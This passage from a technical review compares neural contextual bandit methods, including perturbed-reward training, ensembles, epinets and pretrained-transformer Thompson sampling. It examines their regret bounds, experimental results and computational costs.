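In their 2023 preprint, Ban and colleagues prove a regret bound of about 2√(ΨT) plus a term of order √T. Ψ is the smallest total squared error, over all the contexts and rewards, that a network can achieve with weights near their starting values. If Ψ stays constant, the bound grows as √T and doesn't depend on an effective dimension.

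But a sufficiently wide network can memorise arbitrary rewards, including the coin flips in the earlier example, where every algorithm loses 0.25 per round. Ψ would then be small even though regret grows linearly, so the bound can't hold as generally as stated. Related bounds include a term for how far the weights must move from their starting values, which would be large for coin flips. Ban and colleagues say they removed this term.

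EE-Net had lower regret than linear and neural versions of ε-greedy, Thompson sampling and UCB on four real datasets. Anand and Liaw's results for ε-greedy suggest that standard classification datasets often need little deliberate exploration, so better reward predictions alone could explain EE-Net's lower regret. The Wheel bandit would be a harder test, because an algorithm that settles on the safe arm sees no prediction errors on the other arms and so can't learn a bonus for them.

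## Perturbed rewards, ensembles and epinets: randomness without a covariance matrix

LMC-TS adds noise to every training step. A simpler way to draw a random reward model is to add noise to the training data or the starting weights and then train the network as usual. The algorithm plays whichever arm the resulting network ranks highest. It needs no covariance matrix, but each new draw instead requires another training run or another stored network. An epinet, a small add-on network with a random input, avoids most of this extra training and storage by producing many different predictions from one trained model.

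### Adding noise to past rewards

Jia and colleagues call their algorithm NPR, for "neural bandit with perturbed rewards". It first plays every arm once. In each later round, it takes three steps:

1. It adds a new random number from N(0, ν²) to every past reward.
2. It retrains the network on the altered rewards, using the same loss as NeuralTS.
3. It plays the arm with the highest prediction.

A linear model shows why this resembles Thompson sampling. If γₛ is the noise added to reward rₛ, the ridge estimate becomes

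θ̃ = V⁻¹ Σₛ(rₛ + γₛ)xₛ = θ̂ + V⁻¹ Σₛγₛxₛ.

The added noise averages zero, so θ̃ is centred on θ̂. Its covariance is

ν²V⁻¹(Σₛxₛxₛᵀ)V⁻¹ = ν²V⁻¹(V − λI)V⁻¹ = ν²(V⁻¹ − λV⁻²).

LinTS draws from a distribution with covariance ν²V⁻¹ when α = ν. The perturbed estimate therefore has the right covariance except for the term λV⁻², which comes from the prior. This term is small for arms with a lot of data and large for arms with little. The table shows the variances for an arm with its own feature when λ = ν = 1.

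| Times played | Posterior variance | Part from reward noise | Missing part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| 9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

In the two-arm example from the first section, the algorithm would choose the second arm 27% of the time with reward noise alone, compared with 32% under LinTS. The difference is much more serious for an untried arm, whose prediction doesn't vary at all, so NPR has to play every arm once at the start.

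The regret bound for NPR is of order d̃√T, like those for NeuralTS and NeuralUCB. To make up for the missing variance, the theorem uses noise larger by a factor that depends on how well the first K trials cover the arms. With two independent arms and λ = 1, the factor is √2. This works for a fixed set of arms, but a news website keeps adding articles. If a new article's gradient features are unlike any earlier ones, the reward noise barely affects its prediction, so NPR may never show it.

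On synthetic problems, Jia and colleagues found that NPR had about as much regret as NeuralTS and NeuralUCB with the full 7,460 by 7,460 matrix. NPR's running time stayed stable as the number of arms and the size of the network grew, while the running times of NeuralTS and NeuralUCB rose. On data from the music service Last.fm, where each round offered 25 artists, NPR did better than the diagonal versions of both algorithms.

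NPR saves time and memory in choosing an arm, but it has to retrain on the whole history to get a new draw. If it trained only every 50 rounds, it would act greedily on the same network in between, whereas NeuralTS would still sample every round. Jia and colleagues call the model update the key bottleneck. Generating the random numbers takes little computation by comparison. NPR draws about 50 million of them over 10,000 rounds, fewer than LMC-TS would draw in a single round with its CIFAR-10 network.

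### Starting from a random model

A random starting point can supply the missing part of the variance. In a linear model with reward noise of variance 1, the algorithm draws θ₀ from the prior N(0, I/λ) and replaces the usual penalty with λ‖θ − θ₀‖². This adds λV⁻¹θ₀ to the estimate, and the covariance of that added term is λV⁻², exactly the missing part. The algorithm in *Sharp analysis of linear ensemble sampling* (Janz, Akhavan and Szepesvári, 2026) uses both reward noise and a random starting vector, so its covariance is proportional to V⁻¹.

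Sample-then-optimise applies the random starting point to neural networks. For every choice, Dai and colleagues draw new starting weights, train the network with a penalty for moving away from them, and pick the option with the highest prediction. They also add a fixed random function to the network's output to represent the earlier layers' share of the uncertainty. This is needed because an untrained network's output is a weighted sum of its last-layer features, so its randomness represents only the last layer's share.

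On a one-dimensional test problem, the version without this function explored too little and never found the best option.

Dai and colleagues state that if the network is infinitely wide, the trained function is an exact posterior draw. This seems to be true only when the rewards have no noise, because the printed algorithm trains on the observed rewards without perturbing them. In the linear case, this leaves only the variance in the last column of the table. After nine trials, the standard deviation would be 0.10 instead of 0.32. Adding noise to the rewards as well, as Janz and colleagues do, would fix this.

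Their regret bound for infinitely wide networks assumes that the reward function is drawn from the prior. With 20 features, the bound grows as T^0.975. A version that fits a linear model to gradient features also has a bound for finite networks, but it requires the width to grow like T²⁴, or 10⁹⁶ units per layer for 10,000 rounds.

Sample-then-optimise keeps only one trained network at a time and inverts no large matrix, so training usually takes most of the computation. Comparing options still requires gradients, because the added function depends on the starting network's gradient at each option. NPR could in principle continue from its previous weights, but sample-then-optimise has to start again for every draw. Dai and colleagues designed it for problems such as tuning another machine learning model's settings, where testing each choice can take longer than training the network. Training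 a network from scratch for every visitor to a website would rarely be practical.

### Keeping several networks

Ensemble sampling draws from a stored collection of networks instead of training a new one for each draw. Sun, Wang and Xu (2025), in *Provable Anytime Ensemble Sampling Algorithms in Nonlinear Contextual Bandits*, introduce a neural version called Neural-ES. It plays every arm at least once and then repeats these steps:

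1. It picks one of its m networks at random.
2. It plays the arm that this network ranks highest.
3. It adds the reward to each network's data, with separate noise for each network.
4. It trains all the networks on their updated data.

Each network keeps its old noise, so its training data change by only one observation per round and the algorithm can update it gradually. NPR instead changes every past reward each round. The bootstrapped networks in the early NeuralUCB tests work similarly to these networks, but use resampled data instead of added noise.

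Neural-ES starts all its networks from the same weights, so the ensemble lacks the prior's share of the variance, just as NPR does. Sun and colleagues derive the same variance formula and also increase the noise to compensate. Starting each network from different weights and adding a random function, as in sample-then-optimise, could supply the missing variance without another term in the training loss.

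The regret bound for Neural-ES is of order d̃^1.5·√T, a factor of √d̃ worse than the NeuralTS bound. The proof is looser because the old noise influenced which arms the algorithm played, so it is no longer independent of the data. The theorem also assumes the same K arms in every round. This keeps d̃ from growing with T, but in most applications the contexts change, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

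The required number of networks is of order K log T, with a large constant. For 50 arms, 10,000 rounds and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 1.4 million networks if each has the proof's 5% chance of being optimistic. Sun and colleagues used ten in their main experiments.

The theorem's settings also depend on T, which is often unknown in advance. The anytime version of Neural-ES handles this by restarting at rounds 100, 261, 685 and so on, each interval about 2.6 times as long as the last. This raises the regret bound by a factor of at most 3.3. In a run of 10,000 rounds, the last restart comes after round 4,697 and discards all the data collected so far. Sun and colleagues keep the old data in their version for generalised linear models, but say this doesn't work for networks because the theorem's width and learning rate change with T. In practice, people don't set the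 width from the theorem, so they would have little reason to discard the data.

### How Neural-ES performed

Sun and colleagues tested Neural-ES on two synthetic problems with 50 fixed arms, 20 features and 10,000 rounds. In one, the reward depends on the distance between an arm and a hidden point. In the other, it is a quadratic function of the features. All results are averages over 50 runs.

| Algorithm | Regret, distance problem | Regret, quadratic problem |
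|---|---|---|
| Neural-ES | 627 ± 58 | 1,050 ± 69 |
| NeuralTS | 926 ± 69 | 1,152 ± 57 |
| NeuralUCB | 1,270 ± 81 | 1,174 ± 58 |
| NeuFastCB | 1,088 ± 69 | 1,122 ± 73 |
| NeuSquareCB | 1,103 ± 70 | 1,116 ± 86 |
| EE-Net | 1,199 ± 64 | 1,212 ± 77 |

Neural-ES has a clear advantage on the distance problem but a small one on the quadratic problem, where its regret varied from 1,021 to 1,075 between experiments that apparently used the same settings. NPR had a regret of 1,187 there.

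Increasing the ensemble from ten networks to 10,000 lowered regret on the quadratic problem by only about 5%, from 1,075 to 1,018. Ten networks are evidently enough for this problem, although they can't represent the posterior in much detail.

The algorithm also added much less noise than an exact posterior draw would require. Its added noise had a standard deviation of 0.1, while the noise already in the rewards had a standard deviation of 0.5. In a linear model, predictions would then vary at most a fifth as much as under the posterior. As with LMC-TS on linear problems, some of the algorithm's success may come from exploring less than Thompson sampling would.

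Choosing an arm took about as long with Neural-ES as with NPR, and much less time than with NeuralTS or NeuralUCB, because Neural-ES needs predictions from only the one network picked for that round. Sun and colleagues also report faster training than for NPR, partly because Neural-ES doesn't redraw old noise. But redrawing takes at most a few seconds over a whole run, so it can't explain a large difference. They trained the ten networks in parallel, which shortens the training time but doesn't reduce the total computation. Training and memory are an ensemble's main computational demands, and both grow in proportion to the number of networks.

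### How many models an ensemble needs

For linear models, Janz and colleagues prove that an ensemble of order d log T models matches the d^1.5·√T regret bound for LinTS, even with infinitely many arms. They prove that an ensemble of at most d/2 models can have linear regret.

Suppose a problem has 20 features, and an arm can be any vector of length at most 1. Each model plays the arm that points in the direction of its parameter vector. If ten models start with random parameter vectors, all the arms they play are linear combinations of those ten vectors, and the resulting data can't move any model out of this ten-dimensional space. For some true parameter vectors of length 1, the best arm in the space earns on average at most 71% of the best possible reward, so the ensemble loses on average at least 29% of that reward in every round.

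This failure depends on the models determining the arms' directions. Arms from a fixed list can point outside the space spanned by the starting vectors. In Sun and colleagues' test with 200 arms and 100 features, ten linear models had a regret of 434, compared with 477 for LinTS.

*Linear Ensemble Sampling with Smaller Ensembles*, by Hwang and Oh (2026), reduces the required ensemble size to order d log d + d log log T. Their algorithm draws new noise for every model whenever V has grown by a set factor in some direction since the last refresh. With K arms, its regret bound is of order d√(T log K), the same as for Thompson sampling. Refreshing the noise limits how long it can influence the choice of arms, and this prolonged influence weakens the Neural-ES bound.

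In a simulation with 30 features and 10,000 rounds, this algorithm used 178 models and took 0.180 seconds. The earlier algorithm used 553 models and took 0.259 seconds, with similar regret. Both ensemble sizes omit the constants in the theorems. With its constant, the theorem of Janz and colleagues would require about a million models.

It is unclear whether the same refresh rule would help with neural networks. The rule depends on V, and when the features are network gradients, V is the large matrix that ensembles are supposed to avoid. Refreshing the noise at fixed times would be easier, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

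For linear models, an ensemble is probably not worth using just to save computation. Janz and colleagues point out that updating the ensemble takes more operations per round than exact Thompson sampling, because the algorithm must recompute every model. Ensembles have the advantage when an exact posterior draw is impractical, as it is with large networks.

### Epinets

An epinet replaces the separate networks of an ensemble with one main network and a small additional network. The additional network takes a random vector z, called the epistemic index, as an input. The prediction for an arm is

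f(x) + (g(x, z) + p(x, z))ᵀz,

where f is the main network, g is a trainable network and p is a random network that never changes. Each value of z gives a different reward model. The algorithm draws z once per round, uses it for every arm, and plays the arm with the highest prediction. Similar arms therefore get similar draws.

In a simplified case, z is a single standard normal number, and p gives 0.3 for each of two arms. Before training, g is zero, so both predictions have a standard deviation of 0.3. If the algorithm trains on rewards from the first arm, using many values of z for each reward, g learns to give −0.3 for that arm, which cancels the random term. The random term remains for the second arm, provided the network can tell the two arms apart.

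Zhu and Van Roy's *Scalable Neural Contextual Bandit for Recommender Systems* (2023) applies epinets to recommendation. Its system, ENR, gives the additional network a representation of the user, a representation of the item, and the product of the two. An ordinary epinet uses the main network's last-layer features, which may have lost some of this information. ENR's index has five entries.

ENR's training rule doesn't add noise to the rewards. Its loss for an observed arm is lowest when every index z gives the same prediction, even if the algorithm has seen only one noisy click. ENR may therefore stop exploring an arm too soon, as sample-then-optimise may without reward noise.

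ENR still did well on MIND, a dataset of Microsoft news recommendations, over 375,000 rounds. Among methods that used neural collaborative filtering as the main network, greedy choice had a click rate of 18.1%, ε-greedy 18.2%, last-layer NeuralUCB 20.3%, last-layer NeuralTS 20.7%, an ensemble 20.9% and an ordinary epinet 21.9%. ENR, which has a different architecture, reached 22.8%, so about half of its gain over the ensemble came from using an epinet and the other half from the architecture.

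These results differ from Anand and Liaw's, where ε-greedy often beat the more elaborate methods. News recommendation may require more deliberate exploration than classification datasets with a few arms. Here, every method that estimated uncertainty did much better than greedy choice, whether or not it used random draws.

### Which methods were 10 and 100 times slower

Last-layer NeuralTS and NeuralUCB were both over ten times as slow as ENR on MIND and over 100 times as slow on KuaiRec, a dataset of user ratings with 3,327 items to choose from in every round. Zhu and Van Roy write that the two algorithms need "10x and 100x inference time", giving one figure for each dataset rather than for each algorithm.

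The table gives times in seconds. All methods except ENR use the collaborative filtering network.

| Method | MIND, choice | MIND, training | KuaiRec, choice | KuaiRec, training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 0.0008 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.31 |
| Last-layer NeuralUCB | 0.014 | 0.16 | 1.71 | 0.35 |
| Last-layer NeuralTS | 0.013 | 0.16 | 1.72 | 0.36 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 0.0062 | 0.15 | 0.042 | 0.36 |
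| Ensemble | 0.0008 | 0.93 | 0.020 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary epinet | 0.0012 | 0.16 | 0.015 | 0.37 |
| ENR | 0.00095 | 0.18 | 0.012 | 0.38 |

A deterministic bound can be slower to compute than a random draw because it needs an uncertainty estimate for every arm. ENR avoids this by drawing one index and then only making predictions. NeuralTS also samples, but it computes an uncertainty estimate for every arm, so it was as slow as NeuralUCB.

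Much of the difference also seems to come from the implementation. Zhu and Van Roy explain that both algorithms need a separate gradient calculation for each item. This is unnecessary for the last layer, because its gradients are just the last-layer features. Neural-LinUCB uses the features directly and was about 40 times as fast as last-layer NeuralUCB on KuaiRec, but it still took 3.5 times as long as ENR.

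Including training time changes the comparison further. On MIND, one choice plus one training update takes 0.181 seconds with ENR, 0.173 with last-layer NeuralTS and 0.156 with Neural-LinUCB. On KuaiRec, ENR takes 0.39 seconds and Neural-LinUCB 0.40. The ensemble takes 1.52 seconds there, nearly all of it in training. An epinet avoids that extra training time and adds less than 1% to the number of weights.

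For a website, the time to choose can still matter more than the total time, because a visitor waits for the choice but not for the training. A delay of 1.7 seconds would be unacceptable on most websites, while Neural-LinUCB's 0.042 seconds would usually be fine.

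## PFN-TS: posterior draws from a pretrained transformer

The methods so far all train a reward model on the bandit's own data, usually many times. *PFN-TS* (Tan, Ng and colleagues, 2026) instead gives the past contexts and rewards as input to a pretrained transformer, whose weights stay fixed during the run. *In-Context Decision Making for Optimizing Complex AutoML Pipelines* (2025) had already used similar networks for posterior sampling to choose between machine learning pipelines.

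### Learning to predict from a table

A prior-data fitted network (PFN) learns from millions of synthetic datasets. Each one goes through the following steps:

1. A simulator draws a random rule for generating data, such as a set of causal relationships between columns.
2. It generates a table of examples from that rule and hides the outcomes in some of the rows.
3. The network reads the complete rows and the features of a hidden one, and outputs a probability distribution for the missing outcome.
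4. A training step adjusts the weights to make the true outcome more probable.

The best possible output is the Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the rules the simulator could have drawn, weighted by their probability given the visible rows. *TabCUQ* (Shi, Liu and Guo, 2026) shows that the training loss equals a constant plus the average KL divergence between this prediction and the network's. Training therefore pushes the network towards Bayesian prediction, with the simulator as the prior, without computing a posterior.

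After pretraining, the network can predict outcomes for a new table in a single forward pass. PFN-TS uses the network from *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026). It has about 28 million weights, and its pretraining took 24.5 GPU-days on about 35 million synthetic datasets. Someone running a bandit doesn't have to repeat the pretraining.

### The noise problem

A PFN predicts the next reward, including its noise, but Thompson sampling needs the uncertainty about the mean reward. Suppose an arm's click rate is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. An ideal PFN predicts a click with probability 0.5 both before any data and after 500 clicks in 1,000 trials, but the standard deviation of the click rate falls from 0.29 to 0.016. Regret was much higher when Tan and colleagues drew from the predicted reward distribution.

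*Uncertainty Decomposition for Bayes-Filtered Transformers via Bayesian Predictive Inference* (Fortini, Petrone and colleagues, 2026) recovers the missing uncertainty from how much the prediction changes as data arrive. In the click example, the kth reward r changes the predicted click rate from m to m + (r − m)/(k + 2). Multiplying the change by k gives roughly r − m, the noise in one reward. The average of k² times the squared change therefore approaches V, the variance of a reward. The variance of the click rate after n rewards is V/n. With V = 0.25 and n = 1,000, the standard deviation is 0.016, as before.

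The same reasoning applies to predictions that depend on context. An ideal Bayesian prediction is not expected to drift in either direction, so its future changes are uncorrelated and their variances add. If the ith change has variance V/i², the changes after the nth have a total variance of about V/n. With unlimited data, those changes would take the prediction to the true mean, so their total variance measures how uncertain the mean is now.

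This method needs a prediction from every prefix of the history: the first observation, the first two, and so on. With 1,000 observations and ten arms, it makes 10,000 predictions per round.

### The prefix grid for 1,000 observations

PFN-TS instead uses prefixes that double in size. If m_j is the prediction from the first t_j observations and D_j = m_j − m_{j−1}, the variance estimate is

V̂ = (1/J) Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ², with wⱼ = tⱼtⱼ₋₁/(tⱼ − tⱼ₋₁).

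The change D_j has variance of about V(1/t_{j−1} − 1/t_j), which equals V/w_j, so each term in the sum averages about V. When each prefix is twice as long as the one before, w_j equals t_j.

For 1,000 observations there are nine prefixes and eight changes. The table shows what might happen for one arm and one visitor.

| Observations used | Predicted click rate | Change | Weight × change² |
|---|---|---|---|
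| 2 | 0.50 | – | – |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| 8 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.23 |
| 16 | 0.61 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| 32 | 0.53 | −0.08 | 0.20 |
| 64 | 0.58 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| 128 | 0.61 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| 256 | 0.57 | −0.04 | 0.41 |
| 512 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.20 |

The last column averages 0.20, so the variance of the mean is 0.20/512 and its standard deviation is 0.020. PFN-TS draws one number from a normal distribution with mean 0.59 and standard deviation 0.020, does the same for the other arms, and plays the arm with the highest draw. A UCB algorithm could instead add a multiple of the same standard deviation to the prediction, and it would take just as long.

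The last 488 observations have no effect until the 1,024th arrives. Using all 1,000 would make the standard deviation about 28% smaller.

An average of eight terms is also imprecise. If the changes are roughly Gaussian, V̂ is typically off by about 50%. Halving that error takes 32 terms, which require more than eight billion observations. Tan and colleagues prove that V̂ converges to V, but the convergence is too slow for the result to mean much in practice.

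### Storing the tables

A transformer compares the rows of a table with one another, so processing n rows takes time that grows with n². But it can store the results and reuse them for later predictions from the same table. PFN-TS stores the results for every prefix. Between 512 and 1,023 observations the prefixes stay the same, so each round only compares the new contexts with the stored tables. With one history shared by all arms, a run of 10,000 rounds needs only 13 tables.

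A greedy algorithm would need only the largest prefix. With 1,000 observations, the uncertainty estimate takes nine predictions per arm instead of one. The smaller prefixes are quicker to process because they have fewer rows: all nine prefixes contain 1,022 rows in total, and the largest has 512 of them. Choosing an arm therefore takes between two and nine times as much work with the estimate, depending on how much of the time is fixed overhead.

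*Bootstrap-Conditioned Action Selection with Tabular Foundation Models* describes an alternative that does not estimate variance. In each round, the method gives the frozen network a random resample of the history and plays the arm with the highest prediction. This takes one table instead of nine, but the table changes every round, so nothing stored earlier can be reused. The method might also explore too much, since Shi and colleagues found that ordinary resampling can greatly exaggerate how much such predictions vary.

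PFN-TS can keep a separate history for each arm or one shared history with extra columns that identify the arm. It starts with both, and after round 2,048 it keeps only the one whose predictions have matched the rewards better. With a shared history, it still draws each arm's reward independently, as NeuralTS does, although the arms' errors are related. Tan and colleagues call the shared version a heuristic, and their regret theorem covers only separate histories.

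### A penalty for every remaining round

The theorem compares PFN-TS with exact Thompson sampling under the PFN's prior. Averaged over reward functions drawn from that prior,

regret of PFN-TS ≤ regret of exact sampling + 2B Σₜ (T − t + 1)εₜ.

Here the expected difference in reward between any two arms is at most 2B. The error εₜ is the total variation distance between the two algorithms' choices in round t, for the worst-case context and history. This distance is the largest difference in the probability the two algorithms give to any set of arms.

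The proof runs the two algorithms side by side and makes them agree as often as possible. They first disagree in round t with probability at most εₜ. From then on their data differ, so the proof allows for a loss of 2B in that round and every later one.

With 2B = 1, 10,000 rounds and a constant error of 0.001, this penalty is about 50,000, five times the largest possible regret. Keeping it below 100 would require an error of about 0.000002.

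The warm-up alone makes the bound grow linearly. PFN-TS begins by playing each arm five times in a fixed order. With two arms and the same prior for both, exact sampling would play each arm half the time in the first round, but PFN-TS always plays the first arm. So ε₁ is 0.5, and the first term of the sum already contributes half the largest possible regret. In practice an algorithm soon recovers from one different choice, but the proof doesn't account for this.

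The variance formula also relies on the network's predictions having almost no drift. Fortini and colleagues report that TabPFN, another widely used PFN, violates the strict no-drift condition, and that tests of a weaker condition, similar to the one Tan and colleagues assume, were inconclusive. A small transformer they trained on coin flips failed a condition of this kind.

Direct tests of the uncertainty are more informative. Tan and colleagues checked how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean. The intervals were too narrow on a linear problem but about right on a nonlinear one. A variance estimate also doesn't measure bias. On seven real tasks with small tables, Shi and colleagues found that 95% intervals based only on variation contained the reference value 61% to 84% of the time on average. If the network underestimated an arm's reward in this way, the bandit would try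 that arm too rarely.

### Bayesian forests with scheduled refreshes

Three months earlier, several of the same researchers had published Bayesian forest Thompson sampling (BFTS), the decision-tree algorithm mentioned earlier, which reuses a stored pool of draws. BFTS uses 100 small trees for each arm. To sample from the posterior, it repeatedly proposes a small change to a tree, such as splitting a leaf, and accepts or rejects the change with a Metropolis rule like the one in MALA. It then redraws the leaf values and the noise variance.

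BFTS runs this sampler only when 8 log t, rounded up, increases, which happens each time the history grows by about 13%. With two arms, that is about 56 refreshes in 10,000 rounds, the last two around rounds 8,100 and 9,180. Each refresh runs four chains from scratch, discards the first 500 steps of each and keeps up to 500 more. The algorithm uses every draw before repeating any. A full pool of 2,000 draws is enough for the longest gap between refreshes, so an unlucky draw affects only one round.

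The chains in *BFTS* don't mix well. In its experiments, a standard diagnostic that should be close to 1 had median values between 1.19 and 1.90. But the probabilities of choosing each arm changed little between late checks, and on one nonlinear problem 95% intervals contained the true mean 94.4% of the time. Using four chains instead of one didn't lower regret, and different refresh schedules changed it by only a few per cent. Choosing arms evidently required much less accurate sampling than estimating the tree parameters would.

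BFTS has a Bayesian regret bound that grows as √T, up to logarithmic factors. The bound assumes a fresh exact draw in every round and rewards that come from the forest prior, so it doesn't cover the scheduled version.

### Results on synthetic problems

Tan and colleagues ran both algorithms on eight synthetic problems, with 10,000 rounds and five runs each. PFN-TS had the best average rank, 1.4, followed by BFTS with 2.4 and NeuralTS with 4.0. The table shows the average regret on four of the problems.

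| Problem | PFN-TS | BFTS | NeuralTS | LinTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friedman | 233 | 680 | 5,697 | 15,691 |
| Friedman, different features for each arm | 569 | 684 | 1,376 | 6,530 |
| Linear | 261 | 570 | 521 | 67 |
| Forest prior | 51 | 51 | 198 | 301 |

The result in the first row is less impressive than it looks, because an algorithm could do well on this problem while ignoring the context. The first arm's mean reward is a nonlinear function of five features, and the second arm's is the same function plus 5 sin(πx₁x₂). The features lie between 0 and 1, so the second arm is always better, by 2.62 on average.

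LinUCB had a regret of 26,222 there, almost exactly the regret from playing the first arm in every round. It probably never tried the second arm, because with a multiplier of 1, an untried arm scores only about 2, while the first arm's rewards average 14. PFN-TS and BFTS avoid this problem because they are forced to try every arm. The NeuralTS average is consistent with one run that got stuck on the first arm and four with a regret of about 520.

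Five of the six Friedman problems have this flaw. In the sixth, shown in the second row, the best arm depends on the context, and PFN-TS leads BFTS by much less.

### Classification and mobile health

On eight classification datasets, PFN-TS had the lowest regret on six and BFTS on two.

| Dataset | PFN-TS | BFTS | NeuralTS | LinTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1,499 | 1,549 | 2,985 | 1,785 |
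| Covertype | 3,441 | 3,642 | 5,015 | 3,458 |
| EEG eye state | 626 | 2,271 | 4,978 | 3,649 |
| Gas drift | 351 | 879 | 7,663 | 489 |
| Magic | 998 | 1,477 | 2,031 | 2,083 |
| Mushroom | 37 | 56 | 1,712 | 494 |
| Page blocks | 296 | 272 | 412 | 351 |
| Shuttle | 681 | 108 | 429 | 640 |

NeuralTS was a weak competitor in these tests. On the EEG data, which has two classes, it did no better than guessing. The original NeuralTS experiments gave a regret of 115 on Mushroom.

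PFN-TS probably does poorly on Shuttle because its variance estimate is too small. Most of the seven arms give zero reward for many rounds, so the predictions used to estimate the variance hardly change. In the click example, an ideal prediction would fall from 0.25 after two zero rewards to 0.17 after four. From this one change, the formula gives a standard deviation of 0.08, but the exact value is 0.14. Tan and colleagues suggest setting a minimum variance.

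A greedy version that always played the arm with the highest predicted reward was competitive when the rewards were easy to learn, but PFN-TS kept an advantage on harder problems. Much of the improvement over other algorithms therefore seems to come from better predictions.

BFTS had the best average rank in its paper's tests on nine datasets. But it uses decision trees, which suit tables better than images, and on the image dataset MNIST its regret was 4,385, compared with 1,701 for NeuralTS.

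Another evaluation used data from Drink Less, an app for people who want to cut down on alcohol. In a 30-day trial, 349 participants randomly received no message, a standard message or a varied one each evening, and the reward was whether they opened the app within an hour. The evaluation replays the 10,470 decisions and lets the algorithm learn only when its choice matches the recorded one, which for BFTS was 31% of the time. *BFTS* estimates that its policy would raise the rate of opening the app from about 9.0% to 12.5%, but a tuned LinTS came within 1.5% of that result. In the later comparison, PFN-TS had the highest estimated value at the end of the trial but did worse than BFTS over shorter periods.

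### Running time and data limits

PFN-TS took a few hours for 10,000 rounds on a high-end graphics card, or about a second per round. BFTS took 33 minutes on Covertype and 44 on MNIST with four processor cores, an average of 0.2 to 0.3 seconds per round. Most of its rounds are much faster than that because nearly all the computation happens at the refreshes. Tan and colleagues don't compare running times in detail because the hardware differed. They note that the graphics card was often idle, and that using one version of the table instead of averaging over the default eight saved a lot of time without noticeably changing regret.

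The size of the history is a more basic limit. Qu and colleagues pretrained their network on tables of up to 60,000 rows. It can process a million rows with 500 features in 450 seconds, using just under 50 gigabytes of graphics memory. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3* (2026) gives the number of rows up to which each version of TabPFN has kept its leading accuracy: 1,000 for the first, 10,000 for the second, 100,000 for version 2.5 and a million for version 3. Version 3 averages over variants of the table, and the stored results for a million rows take about 7 gigabytes per variant. The Yahoo news record, with 33 million events, would exceed all these limits, so the algorithm would have to discard or summarise most of its history.

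Many arms are also a problem, because a shared history needs an extra column for each arm and Qu and colleagues pretrained on at most 100 features. Each of the 3,327 items in KuaiRec would require either an extra column or its own history, and most of those histories would be nearly empty.

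## Where the computing goes: the methods side by side

Measured running times depend on the hardware, the training schedule and the quality of the code. Counting multiplications excludes these factors and makes it easier to see which part of each method's computation grows with the size of the network, the number of arms or the length of the history.

### Counting the operations

A network with p weights uses each weight about once per prediction, so scoring K arms takes about Kp multiplications. Computing the gradient for one input takes about 2p more. One training step on all t past observations therefore takes about 3tp multiplications, and a training run of J steps takes about 3Jtp.

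With the full matrix U, NeuralUCB and NeuralTS also compute h = U⁻¹g for each arm, where g is the arm's gradient features. Each of these products takes p² multiplications. Inverting U from scratch takes on the order of p³, but the algorithm doesn't have to do this every round. Playing an arm changes U only by ggᵀ/m, where m is the network's width, so the new inverse is

U⁻¹ − hhᵀ/(m + gᵀh).

The rank-one update takes about p² multiplications. The diagonal version needs only about 2p multiplications per arm, in addition to computing the gradient. A last-layer method with d features takes about d² multiplications per arm and another d² for its update.

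In the table, S is the number of Langevin steps and M is the number of networks in an ensemble. The last column leaves out the past observations, which all these methods keep for retraining.

| Method | One training run | Uncertainty, per round | Choice, per round | Numbers stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 3Jtp | none | Kp | p |
| NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, full matrix | 3Jtp | 2Kp + (K + 1)p² | Kp | p + p² |
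| NeuralUCB and NeuralTS, diagonal | 3Jtp | 4Kp | Kp | 2p |
| Neural-LinUCB | 3Jtp | (K + 1)d² | Kp | p + d² |
| LMC-TS | 3Stp and Sp random numbers | none | Kp | p |
| NPR | 3Jtp and t random numbers | none | Kp | p |
| Neural-ES | 3MJtp | none | Kp | Mp |
| Epinet | slightly over 3Jtp | none | slightly over Kp | slightly over p |

NeuralTS draws K random numbers per round, which NeuralUCB doesn't need. It also updates U with a gradient from the retrained network, so it can't reuse h and needs one more product, which takes p² multiplications. PFN-TS doesn't fit the table because it never trains on the bandit's data, and its work grows with the number of past observations it takes as input.

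### A network with 7,460 weights

In Jia and colleagues' simulations, p was 7,460, roughly the number of parameters in a network with 50 inputs and two hidden layers of 64 units. The full matrix has about 56 million entries and takes up 223 megabytes in single precision, while the diagonal takes up 30 kilobytes.

Suppose there are ten arms, 1,000 past rounds and 100 steps in a training run. The run takes 2.2 billion multiplications. With the full matrix, computing the ten standard deviations takes 0.56 billion, and the rank-one update takes 0.06 billion. Inverting the matrix from scratch would take about 415 billion, or 185 times as many as the training run. With only the diagonal, the uncertainty estimate takes 0.3 million. NeuralTS then draws ten random numbers, one for each arm.

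The next table gives the total per round in millions of multiplications, if the algorithm still explores afresh in every round.

| Method | Training every round | Training every 50 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | 2,240 | 45 |
| NeuralUCB, new inversion each round | 418,000 | 416,000 |
| NeuralUCB, rank-one updates | 2,850 | 660 |
| NeuralUCB, diagonal | 2,240 | 45 |
| Neural-LinUCB | 2,240 | 45 |
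| LMC-TS or NPR | 2,240 | not possible |
| Neural-ES, ten networks | 22,400 | 450 |

Jia and colleagues describe NeuralUCB and NeuralTS as repeatedly inverting the covariance matrix. If their code did this from scratch, rank-one updates would have cut the arithmetic of arm selection by a factor of almost 700, not counting an occasional fresh inversion to clear rounding errors. Some of the slowness they measured may have been avoidable. But rank-one updates don't reduce memory use, so they wouldn't help with the MNIST network, whose full matrix takes 2.5 terabytes.

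These counts don't translate directly into seconds. When Bui and colleagues retrained every ten rounds on MNIST, NeuralUCB spent nearly three times as long selecting arms as training, although the counts suggest that the diagonal version's uncertainty estimate takes almost no time compared with training. One likely reason is that training handles many observations in parallel, while code that computes the arms' gradients one at a time leaves most of a graphics card idle.

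### When the draw is the expensive part

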